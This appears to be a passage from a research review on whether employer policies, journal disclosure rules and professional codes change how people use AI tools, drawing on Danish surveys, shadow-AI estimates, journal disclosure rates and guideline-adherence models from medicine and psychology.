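Makridis looked for what leads employees to see a clear AI strategy, which is vaguer than a usage rule. The best predictor was the quality of their managers' feedback. Makridis concludes that employees infer the strategy more from their managers' daily behaviour than from formal policy. That is plausible, since a worker who sees a manager use a chatbot in a meeting learns something about the rules without reading the policy. However, the coefficient on feedback was only about 4 points, and contented employees may rate both the feedback and the strategy highly.

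Part of the 27-point gap may also arise because frequent AI users are more likely to find the strategy clear. Senior leaders were about twice as likely as staff without managerial duties to use AI frequently, and they are the people most likely to find the strategy clear, because they wrote it. On a different question, Makridis found that frequent AI use went with more engagement at work where the strategy was clear. This extra benefit was 0.213 standard deviations when he compared different people, but only 0.064 when he compared the same people over time. If the 27-point gap shrank in the same proportion, it would be about 8 points. There is no particular reason to expect exactly that reduction, but 27 is better read as a ceiling than as an estimate.

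Makridis works for Gallup, which sells employers surveys and management advice, so the firm stands to benefit from a finding that managers decide whether workers adopt AI. The paper discloses the affiliation, and the panel is one of the better sources on American workers. But Kemp's 21-point gap between workers with and without clear policies also came from Gallup, so the two results do not independently confirm each other.

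### Rules seem to reassure cautious people

*Chat First, Worry Later* (2026) surveyed 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT for work, around the beginning of 2024. It compared people whose employers had a policy on generative AI with people whose employers had none. Those with a policy used ChatGPT for a wider range of tasks and knew more about how it stores and processes what they type, although knowledge was poor in both groups.

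Where there was no policy, people who worried more about privacy used ChatGPT less often and for fewer purposes, but worry made less difference where there was one. A likely explanation is that cautious people with a policy know what they may do, while those without one have to judge for themselves. The Danish data fit this explanation. Women were 12 percentage points less likely than men to have used chatbots where employers did not encourage their use, and only 5 points less likely where employers did.

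The privacy study found no sign that the type of policy affected use. This is weak evidence, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT. An employee who obeyed a ban could not take part, so the study could not have detected a ban that worked. The sample is also too small to detect modest effects. Comparing 40 people under one kind of policy with 40 under another would reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, which is larger than the effect of most workplace policies.

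Rules can also change the work people do around AI. In the 2024 Danish survey, about 8% of chatbot users whose employers had taken no initiative said chatbots had brought them new tasks, compared with about 17% where employers had acted. Humlum and Vestergaard sorted workers' descriptions of these tasks and found that 35% of the new AI-related work consisted of reviewing AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Compliance tasks were especially common among people who had taken an employer's course.

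The Danish survey's closest evidence that people carry out a checking rule is that a few AI users have new checking or compliance work. Depending on the occupation, between 53% and 91% of new tasks concerned AI directly. If 17% of users have new tasks, somewhere between 3% and 5% of users have new work that consists of checking or compliance. The true share is probably higher, because people may check AI output without thinking of it as a new task, but this estimate is not evidence that checking has become routine.

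### How much use breaks the rules

The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people between November 2024 and January 2025. Of the employees surveyed, 57% said they hid their AI use, and almost half admitted to breaking company policy, for example by uploading sensitive company information to free public tools. Two-thirds had relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% had made mistakes at work because of AI.

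Only 40% of employees in the survey said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI, which is fewer than the share who admitted to breaking a policy. Both figures can be right. An employee who uploads a client list to a public website may break a confidentiality rule that is much older than ChatGPT. The question may also have gone only to employees who use AI, who made up 58% of the total. In that case the share of all employees who admitted a breach would be nearer to a quarter:

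0.58 × 0.47 = 0.27

Breach rates are also a bad way to judge whether a rule works. A firm with no AI policy has no breaches of one. When it issues a policy, anything staff were already doing that it forbids becomes a breach, and the breach rate jumps. The rate can then stay high even as conduct improves. A fair test would compare how often staff do something, such as paste client data into AI tools, in workplaces with and without a rule against it.

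### Why estimates of shadow AI differ so much

Estimates of shadow AI depend mostly on what the surveyor counts. The Danish figures allow three counts for the same workforce. Under the strictest definition, shadow AI means using a chatbot in spite of a ban. About 6% of workers had a ban and about a fifth of those had used a chatbot, which comes to roughly 1% of all workers. A looser definition adds people who used a chatbot without knowing of any policy that allowed it. Some 31% of workers had no policy or did not know of one, and if they used chatbots at the 41% rate of workplaces where employers did nothing, they add about 13 points. That makes 14%:

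(0.06 × 0.20) + (0.31 × 0.41) = 0.14

The broadest definition counts everyone who has used a chatbot at work when their employer does not supply one. In the Danish data, 59% of workers without a company chatbot had used one at work, although many of their employers had told them they could.

Thomson Reuters' 2026 figure of 34% of professionals measures AI use that the organisation cannot see. In Bitkom's representative survey of German firms, the share that described private use of AI tools as widespread among their staff rose from 4% in 2024 to 8% in 2025. The 8% is probably too low, because the answers came from employers, who cannot count use they do not see.

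Some companies report much higher figures. UpGuard, a security company, reported in 2025 that more than 80% of workers used unapproved AI tools. In the 2024 edition of the Work Trend Index, which Microsoft publishes with LinkedIn, 78% of people who used AI at work said they brought their own tools. Such figures deserve less weight than the Danish or German ones. The companies that publish them sell either software that detects unapproved tools or assistants that employers can approve instead, and alarming figures help to market these products. Many of the figures also come from online panels, whose members spend more time with digital tools than most workers do.

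Microsoft's 78% also covers only AI users, who were 75% of the knowledge workers in its survey, so the share of all knowledge workers who brought their own AI tools to work was 59%. Many employers had no AI rules in 2024, so these workers weren't necessarily breaking any. The Melbourne survey also had a commercial partner, KPMG, which advises companies on governing AI and used the announcement to promote its own approach. But university researchers led the survey, and they reported findings that reflected badly on employers, including how few offered training or guidance.

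### Employers often write the rule after the practice

By the winter of 2023–24, half of Danish workers in the 11 occupations had used ChatGPT, and 72% of those had used it at work. Humlum and Vestergaard concluded that individual workers had driven this growth while many employers stood by or held it back. A year later, only 6% of workers reported a ban and 43% reported encouragement. Some of the employers that changed course offered their own tools. Danske Bank, the country's largest bank, launched an in-house chatbot called DanskeGPT in March 2024. The 2023 survey did not ask about encouragement, so we can't say exactly how many bans turned into permission, but employers clearly became more permissive.

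Bans tend to have a short life elsewhere too.

| Organisation | Ban | What followed | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City public schools | ChatGPT on school devices and networks, January 2023 | The schools dropped the ban, May 2023 | 4 |
| Samsung | Generative AI on company devices, May 2023 | Samsung presented Gauss, its own model, for staff to use, November 2023 | 6 |
| JPMorgan Chase | Restrictions on ChatGPT, February 2023 | The bank had given more than 60,000 staff its own assistant by August 2024 | 18 |
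| US House of Representatives | Microsoft's Copilot on House devices, March 2024 | House leaders announced Copilot for staff, September 2025 | 18 |

The table includes only organisations that later allowed or supplied the kind of tool they had restricted, so these four cases can't show how many bans last. Some bans respond to an incident. Samsung had allowed its chip engineers to use ChatGPT only weeks before the leaks that led to its ban. Its memo to staff called the ban temporary, until the company had a secure way to use the tools. *Chat First, Worry Later* recounts that Australian hospitals banned ChatGPT after medical staff breached patients' privacy by entering their data into it to write clinical reports. The New York schools and the House acted on more general worries about learning and data security.

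Such reversals are a reason to distrust before-and-after comparisons. An employer that bans chatbots in 2023 and provides one in 2024 will see recorded use rise sharply, but some of the increase will be existing use that has moved from private phones to a system that keeps logs. The Swiss transfusion guideline and the revised Australian colonoscopy guideline pose the same problem, because both partly described what doctors had already begun to do.

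### How much of the gap do the rules cause?

Some features of the Danish data support a causal reading. Similar employers made very different choices. A firm's age, size, productivity and ownership explained only about 1% of the variation in encouragement among workers in the same occupation. Among legal professionals, the share of colleagues who reported encouragement was 4% at the lower quartile of workplaces and 54% at the upper quartile. If employers chose their policies almost arbitrarily, comparing workers under different policies is close to an experiment. When Humlum and Vestergaard added controls for the firm and for each worker's mix of tasks, the gap in use fell only from 36.5 to 34.7 percentage points.

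They also accounted for the possibility that keen users are more likely to notice encouragement. When they replaced each worker's own description of the policy with colleagues' descriptions, the association with use doubled to 73 points.

That doubling is a reason for caution about reading the result as an effect of policy. Average use was 60%, and about 42% of workers reported encouragement. A 73-point effect would imply that 29% of people use chatbots where no colleague reports encouragement and 102%, an impossible figure, where all of them do. Part of the explanation is that a straight-line model overshoots at the extremes. But a workplace average also picks up anything else that colleagues share, including a habit of using chatbots that predates the policy.

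The controls cannot remove that habit, because the survey recorded neither when each employer acted nor when each worker started. The two Danish surveys do allow a rough check, since most employers introduced their initiatives between them. In late 2023, 40% of these workers had used ChatGPT for work. In late 2024, 60% had used some chatbot. The 36-point gap in 2024 puts workers with encouragement at about 80.5% and the rest at about 44.5%. Suppose that use would have grown by *g* points everywhere without any encouragement. The group without encouragement then stood at 44.5 − *g* in 2023, and the overall average of 40% fixes where the other group stood:

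gap already there in 2023 = (40 − (44.5 − *g*)) / 0.43

| Growth that would have happened anyway | Gap already there in 2023 | Gap left for encouragement to explain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1 point | 35 points |
| 10 points | 13 points | 23 points |
| 15 points | 24 points | 12 points |
| 20 points | 36 points | none |

Growth of 5 to 15 points is plausible for a year in which free chatbots improved and spread quickly, so encouragement could explain anywhere from a third of the gap to nearly all of it. The 2023 question covered only ChatGPT, and counting other chatbots would raise the 40% figure and leave less of the gap for encouragement to explain. The calculation also assumes that use would have grown equally fast in both kinds of workplace. This crude calculation suggests that encouragement had some effect, but a smaller one than the headline figures.

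A randomised experiment would settle the question, but the closest ones have tested something other than a rule. In the 2023 survey, Humlum and Vestergaard showed a random set of workers what experts thought ChatGPT could do for their particular job tasks. This moved workers' beliefs about 15% of the way towards the experts' view, and more than half of that shift lasted two weeks, but the workers were no more likely to have used ChatGPT in that time. Although 55% of participants signed up for a sheet on how to use ChatGPT in their job, only 18% opened it. Two weeks is a short time, but the result resembles Cochrane's finding from leaflets sent to doctors that information alone changes conduct very little.

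In a trial cited by Humlum and Vestergaard, Dillon and colleagues gave randomly chosen workers in many firms access to Microsoft's Copilot. Take-up varied greatly between firms. Because the workers were chosen at random, keen workers seeking out the tool cannot explain the difference, but rules, managers or the kind of work each firm does could.

### Permission seems to work faster than prohibition

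On this evidence, permissive rules change conduct faster. Most Danish initiatives were less than a year old when the second survey asked about them, so a gain of 12 to 35 points from encouragement would have taken a year at most. Use of the medical procedures in Balas and Boren's review rose by 3.2 points a year. The difference in speed is large, although the comparison favours employers, because trying a chatbot once is much easier than treating patients correctly every time and many workers already wanted to do what their employers encouraged.

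Bans are associated with a gap of about 40 points in use, which looks just as big. But much of that gap may come from employers that banned tools their staff were not using, and the surveys do not show use falling after a ban. Blocking a website can stop its use on the office network within hours, faster than encouragement could change use, but staff can still reach the site on private phones. Bans also may not last long enough to be worth measuring. An organisation that replaces its ban after six months is unlikely to learn whether staff would have obeyed it for two years.

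Most employers that permit AI also want staff to keep to limits, but permission can make breaches more common by bringing in more users. Suppose one chatbot user in ten pastes confidential text into a public tool. That is 4.1% of the workforce at the 41% level of use found where employers did nothing, and 7.6% at the 76% level found where employers encouraged use. The policy's limits would have to cut the rate among users by 46% just to keep the number of people leaking text from rising. An employer can make that much easier by supplying a chatbot whose contract protects what staff type, because text pasted carelessly then goes somewhere safer. In the Danish survey, only 61% of the employers that encouraged use had supplied a chatbot.

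## Do disclosure rules and codes of ethics work when nobody checks?

Journals and professional bodies see even less of how people work than employers do, so they usually publish a rule and trust people to follow it. Journals ask authors to declare their use of AI, but most who use it appear not to declare it. Professional associations give software developers codes of ethics, and an experiment with the best-known code found no measurable effect on developers' decisions. However, at one conference, nearly two-thirds of papers carried a declaration about a month after the organisers asked for one, so some unchecked rules work better than others.

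### What journals ask for

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025; published in PNAS in 2026) is the largest study of journal rules. It covers 5,114 journals in the top quarter of their fields by citations, and 5.2 million papers from January 2021 to June 2025. In January 2025, about 70% of the journals had a rule on AI use: 3,556 required authors to disclose it, 27 banned it, and 2 allowed it without disclosure. The researchers found no policy for the other 1,529. By October 2025, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure, most of which had previously had no policy.

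Of the journals that allow AI, 96.8% allow it for writing and editing. An author who uses a chatbot to tidy a paragraph is usually within the rules if they disclose it.

### AI writing spread with and without a policy

He and Bu estimated the share of papers containing AI text across a whole group, without trying to identify the individual papers. They based the estimate on how often each adjective appeared in the abstracts, since chatbots favour some adjectives. The arithmetic is the same as for correcting a detector's error rates.

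If "pivotal" made up 1 in 1,000 adjectives in human abstracts and 20 in 1,000 in chatbot ones, a group of abstracts with 4 in 1,000 would have an AI share of (4 − 1) / (20 − 1), or about 16%. He and Bu used all adjectives together and chose the share that made the observed counts most likely. Three other methods, including a commercial detector, gave broadly similar trends.

The estimated share of AI text rose steeply from 2023, with nearly parallel trends in journals with and without a policy. It grew by an average of 4.3% a month in journals with a policy and 6.1% a month in those without, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.72).

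These averages are weaker evidence of "no effect" than they look. Compounded over a year, they would mean growth of 66% against 103%, which favours the journals with policies. The test compared only about 30 monthly figures for each group, so it could easily miss a real difference of that size. Average growth on the logarithmic scale that He and Bu used also depends only on the first and last months, because the months in between cancel out. The AI share was small in early 2023, so a slight error in the starting figure would change the result a lot. The parallel lines are more convincing, and they suggest that any effect on use was modest.

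It is also unclear why a disclosure rule would slow the use of AI. Only the 27 journals with a ban were trying to stop it, and they are too few to analyse separately. Many authors also write a paper before they choose a journal, and send it elsewhere if the first rejects it, so a particular journal's policy can hardly affect how they drafted it.

The study provides almost no evidence of how quickly policies change practice, because He and Bu did not know when each policy began. A journal that adopted its rule in December 2024 counts as having a policy throughout 2023, and one that adopted a rule in March 2025 counts as having none. Papers also take months to appear, so some of those published in 2025 predate their journal's policy. He and Bu acknowledge both problems and say that the effects may not be visible yet. To measure the lag, researchers would need to know when each journal's policy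 began and compare papers submitted before and after that date with papers submitted to journals that had no policy yet.

### Hardly any published papers declare AI use

Disclosure rates are the better test of a disclosure rule. He and Bu searched 75,172 full papers published since 2023 and found 76, or about 0.1%, that declared AI help with writing. The quarterly rate rose from 0.01% at the beginning of 2023 to 0.43% two years later. By then, their estimate of AI use was about 40 times the disclosure rate, so perhaps one in 40 papers with signs of AI use declared it.

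If the one-in-40 figure is right, adherence reached 2.5% roughly two years after the first rules, a gain of a little over one percentage point a year. That is about the same rate as for clot-dissolving drugs for heart attack, the slowest of Balas and Boren's nine medical procedures.

The trend is based on very few disclosures, though. The sample has only 4,513 papers from 2025, so the 0.43% represents at most 19 papers, and the 0.01% represents about one. He and Bu report disclosures from methods and acknowledgements sections, but many journals ask for a separate statement before the references. A few collect it through the submission system or a cover letter, which readers never see. The true rate of disclosure is probably higher than 0.1%, but it would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion.

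Having a rule made little visible difference even to disclosure. About two-thirds of the 76 papers that disclosed AI use came from journals with a policy, roughly what chance would produce, since 70% of journals have one. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* also reports that disclosure rates did not differ significantly between journals with and without a policy. With so few papers, however, only a very large difference could have shown up.

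Smaller studies of single fields find higher but still low rates. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* found statements in 51 of 2,046 empirical articles (2.5%). Nine of the 22 journals had none, and 12 of the other 13 gave authors guidance on disclosure. *Lexical Diffusion* found disclosure statements in 28 of 633 articles (4.4%) in the journal *Ophthalmology Science* between January 2024 and May 2026, when the publisher's guidance was already in place.

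Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, ran a commercial detector on 7,251 articles in *JAMA Network Open*, an American medical journal. It flagged none of the articles from January 2022 and 11.3% of those from March 2025. Of the 195 flagged articles, 6 (3.1%) disclosed AI help with writing. Some of the 195 are surely false alarms, since the detector flagged up to 2.2% of articles in some months before chatbots were popular. But even if a third were false alarms, the share that disclosed would be under 5%. The detector also missed 9 of the 15 articles that disclosed using AI, so it probably missed many that used AI without disclosing it.

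### Asking on the submission form gets more answers

Some journals ask authors about AI use when they submit a paper, rather than relying on them to remember a policy. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) argues for requiring all authors to answer, even those who used no AI tools, as journals already do for conflicts of interest. A missing declaration then stands out, and authors have to think about what to say.

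BMJ Group, a British medical publisher, introduced mandatory questions about AI use in April 2024. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) examined 25,114 manuscripts submitted to 49 of the group's journals between April and November 2024. Authors declared AI use in 1,431 of them (5.7%). In 87% of those cases they had used it to improve their writing, and in only 15 did they declare help with writing code.

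A compulsory question about AI use reaches people who don't already know the disclosure rule, because nobody can submit a paper without seeing it. It also collects answers from the first day, and the BMJ's disclosure rate was already 4.5% in the first month. The rate reached 7.3% by October, according to Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026), a repost of a MedPage Today report. The question cannot prevent misunderstanding or concealment.

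In surveys, between 28% and 76% of researchers say they have used AI in their work. If the same proportions applied to these manuscripts, between 8% and 20% of those involving AI declared it. The true share is probably higher, because someone who once asked a chatbot for a summary has not used AI in every paper since. However, biomedical papers often have many authors, and the one filling in the form may not know whether the others used AI. *Authors self-disclosed use of artificial intelligence in research submissions*, an earlier version of the study, found that each extra author slightly reduced the odds of a declaration, although more authors should mean more chances that somebody used AI. It concludes that mandatory questions may have only limited value by themselves.

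Since August 2023, the JAMA Network, which publishes *JAMA Network Open* and 12 other journals, has asked authors to declare AI use. Authors did so in about 3.3% of the more than 105,000 manuscripts submitted up to October 2025, and the rate rose from 1.71% at the start to 5.97% at the end. This 3.5-fold rise may reflect growing AI use, with authors no more honest about it than before. He and Bu's two growth rates imply that AI text multiplied by somewhere between 3.0 and 4.6 over 26 months. The comparison is rough, since the journals differ and the growth rates are noisy, but it's a good reason not to treat the rise in declarations as evidence of growing compliance.

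For *JAMA Network Open*, declarations made at submission can also be compared with those in published articles. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues report in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* that 4.1% of manuscripts submitted to the journal between September 2023 and May 2025 declared AI use. Wolfrath and colleagues found a declaration in 15 published articles, or 0.2%. Even if all 15 appeared after the journal began asking about AI use, the share for that period would be only about 0.4%. Part of the gap arises because Wolfrath and colleagues counted only help with drafting or editing. Rejected manuscripts were also more likely to include a declaration. But readers still seem to see only a small fraction of the AI use that authors declare to editors.

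Nobody at these journals routinely checks the answers. Roy Perlis, a JAMA Network editor, told MedPage Today that AI use was "absolutely underreported" and that editors "simply have to trust authors to be honest".

### Computer scientists declare far more often

Disclosure rates were about ten times higher at two computer-science conferences. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) used an AI model to extract disclosures from 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference. They checked the model's work against human readers.

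| Where | Period | What researchers counted | Share declaring AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading journals in all fields | Since 2023 | Published text | 0.1% |
| *JAMA Network Open* | 2022 to March 2025 | Published acknowledgements | 0.2% |
| 13 JAMA Network journals | August 2023 to October 2025 | Answers on the submission form | 3.3% |
| *Ophthalmology Science* | January 2024 to May 2026 | Published articles | 4.4% |
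| 49 BMJ journals | April to November 2024 | Answers on the submission form | 5.7% |
| EMNLP | 2025 | Accepted papers and checklists | 40% |
| ICLR | 2026 conference | Submitted papers | 64% |

ICLR published its AI policy in late August 2025, about a month before papers were due, and asked authors to describe their AI use in a separate section. Most authors apparently knew of the request and complied by the deadline. Conferences have unusual advantages in getting quick compliance, because every author has to read the same instructions at the same time and has a deadline to meet. ICLR also threatened to reject papers that hid extensive AI use, although Mohapatra and Pruthi describe enforcement as lax.

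We can't tell how much each of these features contributed. Computer scientists also use AI heavily and talk about it openly, and the papers date from a year or more after the BMJ study. We can't treat the 64% as an adherence rate, because nobody knows how many of the other 36% used AI. Still, the result shows that some authors will declare AI use even when nobody checks each paper.

The quality of the declarations is less impressive. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists which uses authors ought to declare, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Generating synthetic data scored 4.02 and proposing hypotheses 3.54, while editing for readability was among the uses that respondents said rarely needed declaring. At ICLR, 96.5% of statements mentioned editing and 2.1% mentioned synthetic data. Editing is much more common, so this does not prove that authors hid the serious uses,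 but it is what one would expect if people declared what they thought harmless.

Although 71% of the readers surveyed expected authors to take responsibility for the content, only 23% of ICLR statements and 2% of EMNLP statements did so. One declaration, which a detector classed as AI-generated, appeared word for word in 95 ICLR papers with no authors in common. Mohapatra and Pruthi treat this as a sign that some authors write the statement only to satisfy the rule. The 95 are less than 1% of all ICLR statements, though this count would miss any paraphrased copies.

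The rules are partly at fault. None of the four main computing societies tells authors which details to include. Medical-education editors who took part in *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* knew which basics they wanted, such as the names of the tool and the task, but often received statements without them. One editor found the statements "a little messy". In August 2026, three years after it began asking for disclosure, the JAMA Network was still clarifying when and how to disclose, according to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026).

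### An experiment with a code of ethics

Unlike a disclosure rule, a code of ethics is supposed to guide judgement in situations its writers did not foresee, and usually nobody sees whether it did. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional body for computer scientists, adopted its first code in 1972 and revised it in 2018.

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code's effect on 63 software-engineering students and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined joining a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. They told one group that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the other that the backbone was the ACM code, showed them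 a short version and linked to the full text.

Everyone then read 11 short dilemmas in random order and chose between two actions or said they were unsure. In one dilemma, participants decided whether to take company data home to keep working on it, as a Google engineer had done before leaving for Uber. Another resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that made diesel cars run cleaner during emissions tests.

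Answers did not differ significantly between people who saw the code of ethics and people who did not on any of the 11 dilemmas, among students or professionals. Excluding the two students who had not opened or spent time on the page with the code did not change this. In the Volkswagen dilemma, 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code (43%) said they would write the cheating software, as did 21 of the 56 who did not see it (38%).

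The experiment's small size is a serious weakness. With about 50 professionals in each group, it could reliably detect a difference of around 27 percentage points but would usually miss anything much smaller. In Cochrane's reviews, printed guidelines improved medical practice by 2 to 4 points. If the ACM code had an effect of that size, the experiment would almost certainly have missed it. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that a larger sample might give significant results.

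The design also made an effect harder to find. The control group had just heard that their company cared about ethics, so the experiment tested only what the code adds to that message. Participants saw the code once, for a few minutes, while its supporters would expect it to work through years of education and professional life. They also reported only what they intended to do. People usually describe themselves as better behaved than they are, but it isn't obvious why that would hide a difference between two groups if both did so.

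Earlier research is more favourable to codes. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in other fields that found fewer unethical decisions where there was a code, and two that found no effect. They based their own design on one of the latter two. A brief look at a code probably does not change decisions much, and nobody seems to have measured the ACM code's effect precisely enough to say more.

Two side results may matter more than the main one. First, only 39 of the 105 professionals knew that the ACM had a code, 46 years after it adopted one. Passive dissemination can leave most practitioners unaware of a code even after decades, although many of these developers had no connection with the ACM. Second, none of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story would have written the cheating software, compared with 12 of the 44 who did not mention it. Students who follow the news may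 differ in other ways, so knowing the story may not have caused the difference. But it would be worth testing whether employers teach an AI rule more effectively with a case in which somebody got into trouble.

### Responsible-AI principles in development teams

Many technology companies have also published principles for "responsible AI", their usual label for work on fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, in which researchers interviewed, surveyed or observed people who build AI products.

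Studies from 2019 to 2022 often describe decoupling. Many developers did not think fairness or transparency were relevant to their work. Few teams tested their systems for bias, and those that did were usually reacting to a public embarrassment or following one motivated colleague. Studies from 2023 onwards describe specialist jobs, regular testing and better records. In one of them, a researcher went back in 2023 to 26 people first interviewed in 2020, who reported a general shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Following the same people gives stronger evidence than comparing different samples, although it still relies on what they said.

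Deng and colleagues say most technology companies became actively interested in responsible AI in 2018. If so, teams took about five years to go from principles to fairly regular practice, at least in the companies that researchers managed to study. People who work in responsible AI may also be more willing to talk to researchers about it and more likely to notice progress.

The same review gives reasons to doubt how deep the change goes. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that practitioners lack knowledge or training, and more than 100 report that the available tools and guidelines are too general for real projects. Nearly all mention weak support from the organisation, such as deadlines that leave no time for testing. In studies from 2025, practitioners were still struggling to turn company policies into daily tasks. *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software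 Engineering for AI* (2025) also finds that developers have not sufficiently put ethical guidelines into practice.

These counts measure how often a complaint appears in the literature, not how many teams have the problem. Most of the studies were interviews, with an average of 27 people, and only two of the 161 used a controlled experiment. So we know much more about how developers feel about the principles than about whether their products are fairer.

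Where practice did change, companies had usually turned their principles into compulsory checklists and internal audits, built them into purchasing decisions or, in some cases, made good documentation part of how managers judged staff. Law seems to have helped too. Four surveys asked practitioners to rank different concerns, and privacy came top in all four. It also had the strongest legal backing, since the European Union's data-protection law took effect in 2018. The progress since 2023 is therefore weak evidence that unchecked codes work, because by then somebody was checking many of them.

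### Do such rules work slowly, or in other ways?

People who defend unchecked rules can reply that the rules were never meant to change conduct within a year or two. On this view, rules teach newcomers what is normal, and norms take time to form. In a version of this argument, He and Bu suggest that journal policies may be moving some researchers from using AI towards declaring it. But *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) points out that their analysis does not establish that policies caused the rise in disclosure.

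Waiting might still work, but the JAMA Network's declaration rate rose by only about two percentage points a year. Even if only 28% of manuscripts involved AI, the lowest of the survey figures, and that share stayed fixed, full disclosure would take another 11 years at that pace. In medicine, all nine gaps between guidelines and practice that Evensen and colleagues examined remained a decade later. ICLR's experience suggests that a norm can spread within weeks if a community expects it, people receive the request at the right moment and complying takes only a paragraph.

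The argument about responsibility is stronger. A rule that makes authors answerable for every sentence matters when something goes wrong, even if it has little effect on how they normally work. Under such a rule, an author whose paper contains invented references can't blame the chatbot. A compulsory question about AI use also makes it harder to claim to have overlooked the policy, because an author who used AI and ticked "no" has made a false statement. Perlis also thinks that declaring AI use makes authors consider their responsibility, at least for a moment. No study here tests that, and the small share of conference statements that mention responsibility is only weak evidence against it.

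Disclosure can also protect honest authors. Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that if a conference later relies on a detector and wrongly accuses an author, a declaration made at submission is evidence of how much AI the author used. But authors may fear that admitting AI use will count against them. As long as nobody checks, an author who doesn't disclose avoids that risk and loses very little.

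## Why do people not follow the AI rules they are given?

Some people break an AI rule because they have never heard of it, and others because they know it but have a deadline to meet. These causes need different remedies, since sending the policy out again will not help someone who knows what it says but has no usable approved tool. Medicine and psychology each have a standard account of why people don't follow rules, and both fit AI rules fairly well.

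### Two accounts from medicine and psychology

In *Why Don't Physicians Follow Clinical Practice Guidelines?*, Cabana, Rand and colleagues (1999) collected 76 studies, including 120 surveys, of what kept doctors from following guidelines. They sorted the answers into seven barriers. Two concern knowledge, four concern attitudes, and one, behaviour, covers obstacles that stop even a willing doctor. The table gives an invented AI example of each.

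| Barrier | Surveys | Doctors reporting it in the median survey | The same barrier with an AI rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the guideline | 46 | 54.5% | Staff have never seen the policy |
| Unfamiliar with its content | 31 | 56.5% | Staff don't know whether it covers meeting notes |
| Disagreement | 33 | No median given | Staff think the ban is pointless |
| Doubt that they can do it | 19 | 13% | Staff don't know how to anonymise a contract |
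| Doubt that it will help | 8 | 26% | Staff have never seen a leak |
| Habit | 14 | 42% | Staff open the usual chatbot without thinking |
| External obstacles, such as lack of time | 34 | No median given | The approved tool can't read long files |

The barriers can't be ranked by their medians, because each median comes from different surveys about different guidelines. The share of doctors unaware of a guideline ranged from 1% to 84%. Most of the surveys (58%) covered only one kind of barrier, and none covered more than five. A survey can detect only the barriers it covers, and the same is true of an employer's staff survey on AI.

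Psychologists use a more general model, COM-B, in which a behaviour (B) needs capability, opportunity and motivation. Michie, van Stralen and West (2011) developed it in *The behaviour change wheel* after finding that none of 19 existing frameworks covered every way of changing behaviour. They drew partly on American criminal law, in which a prosecutor has to show that the accused had the means, the opportunity and a motive.

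Capability is the physical ability, knowledge and skill to do something. Opportunity is everything outside the person that makes the behaviour possible or prompts it. It can be physical, such as time and tools, or social, such as what colleagues treat as normal. Motivation includes conscious plans and judgements, habits and emotions.

Cabana and colleagues describe a sequence in which a guideline changes knowledge, then attitudes, then behaviour. In COM-B, capability, opportunity and motivation influence one another, and a change in any of them may be enough to change behaviour. Someone who receives a good approved chatbot may switch to it without reading the policy. Cabana and colleagues accept that behaviour can change this way, but expect the change to last longer if knowledge and attitudes change too.

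COM-B also helps analysts look for obstacles that surveys can miss because everyone shares them. Michie and colleagues discuss a study in which doctors who worried about upsetting smokers gave less advice on quitting. Nearly every doctor may also have lacked time, but a shared obstacle can't explain why some doctors gave more advice than others. The worry was therefore not necessarily the thing to fix. In the same way, if nobody at a firm has a good approved tool, comparing staff who obey the AI policy with staff who don't won't show that the tool matters.

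There is less evidence for COM-B than its popularity suggests. Two of its developers separately classified the measures in an English tobacco strategy and agreed on 88% of them. People can therefore apply the labels consistently, but Michie and colleagues left for later the question of whether remedies chosen with the model work better. Implementation researchers also use the Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research, a longer checklist that covers the new practice, the organisation, its surroundings, the people involved and how the change is introduced.

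### Not knowing the rule, or not noticing the AI

The surveys of awareness found that many workers have never seen their employer's AI policy. Those who have seen it may still not know how to apply it. Among the surveys that Cabana and colleagues collected, three measured both doctors' awareness of a guideline and their familiarity with its content. In all three, more doctors were unfamiliar with the content than unaware of the guideline.

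For *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues interviewed 32 senior staff at 27 Australian communications, energy and water operators between December 2025 and April 2026. Participants from 26 of the 27 reported unapproved AI use. They mostly blamed the resulting data breaches on well-meaning people who didn't know which information was sensitive or which tools were approved. Many of the operators ran compulsory training on AI and data, but it rarely covered unapproved tools.

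These are managers' explanations of other people's conduct, and a manager may well prefer to report ignorance rather than defiance. Still, some breaches do happen without any decision by the user. Several participants said suppliers had switched on AI features in software the organisation already used. Avi Staiman, who has trained more than 30,000 researchers in using AI, writes in The Scholarly Kitchen, an academic publishing blog, that authors may not realise they have anything to declare when their university's software has an assistant built into its search and email.

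### Unclear and contradictory guidance

About 40% of professionals in the Thomson Reuters survey reported contradictory directions that both encouraged and discouraged using AI. Half of the respondents said they had not yet discussed AI with clients, and Runyon adds that most clients had given their outside law firms no direction on it.

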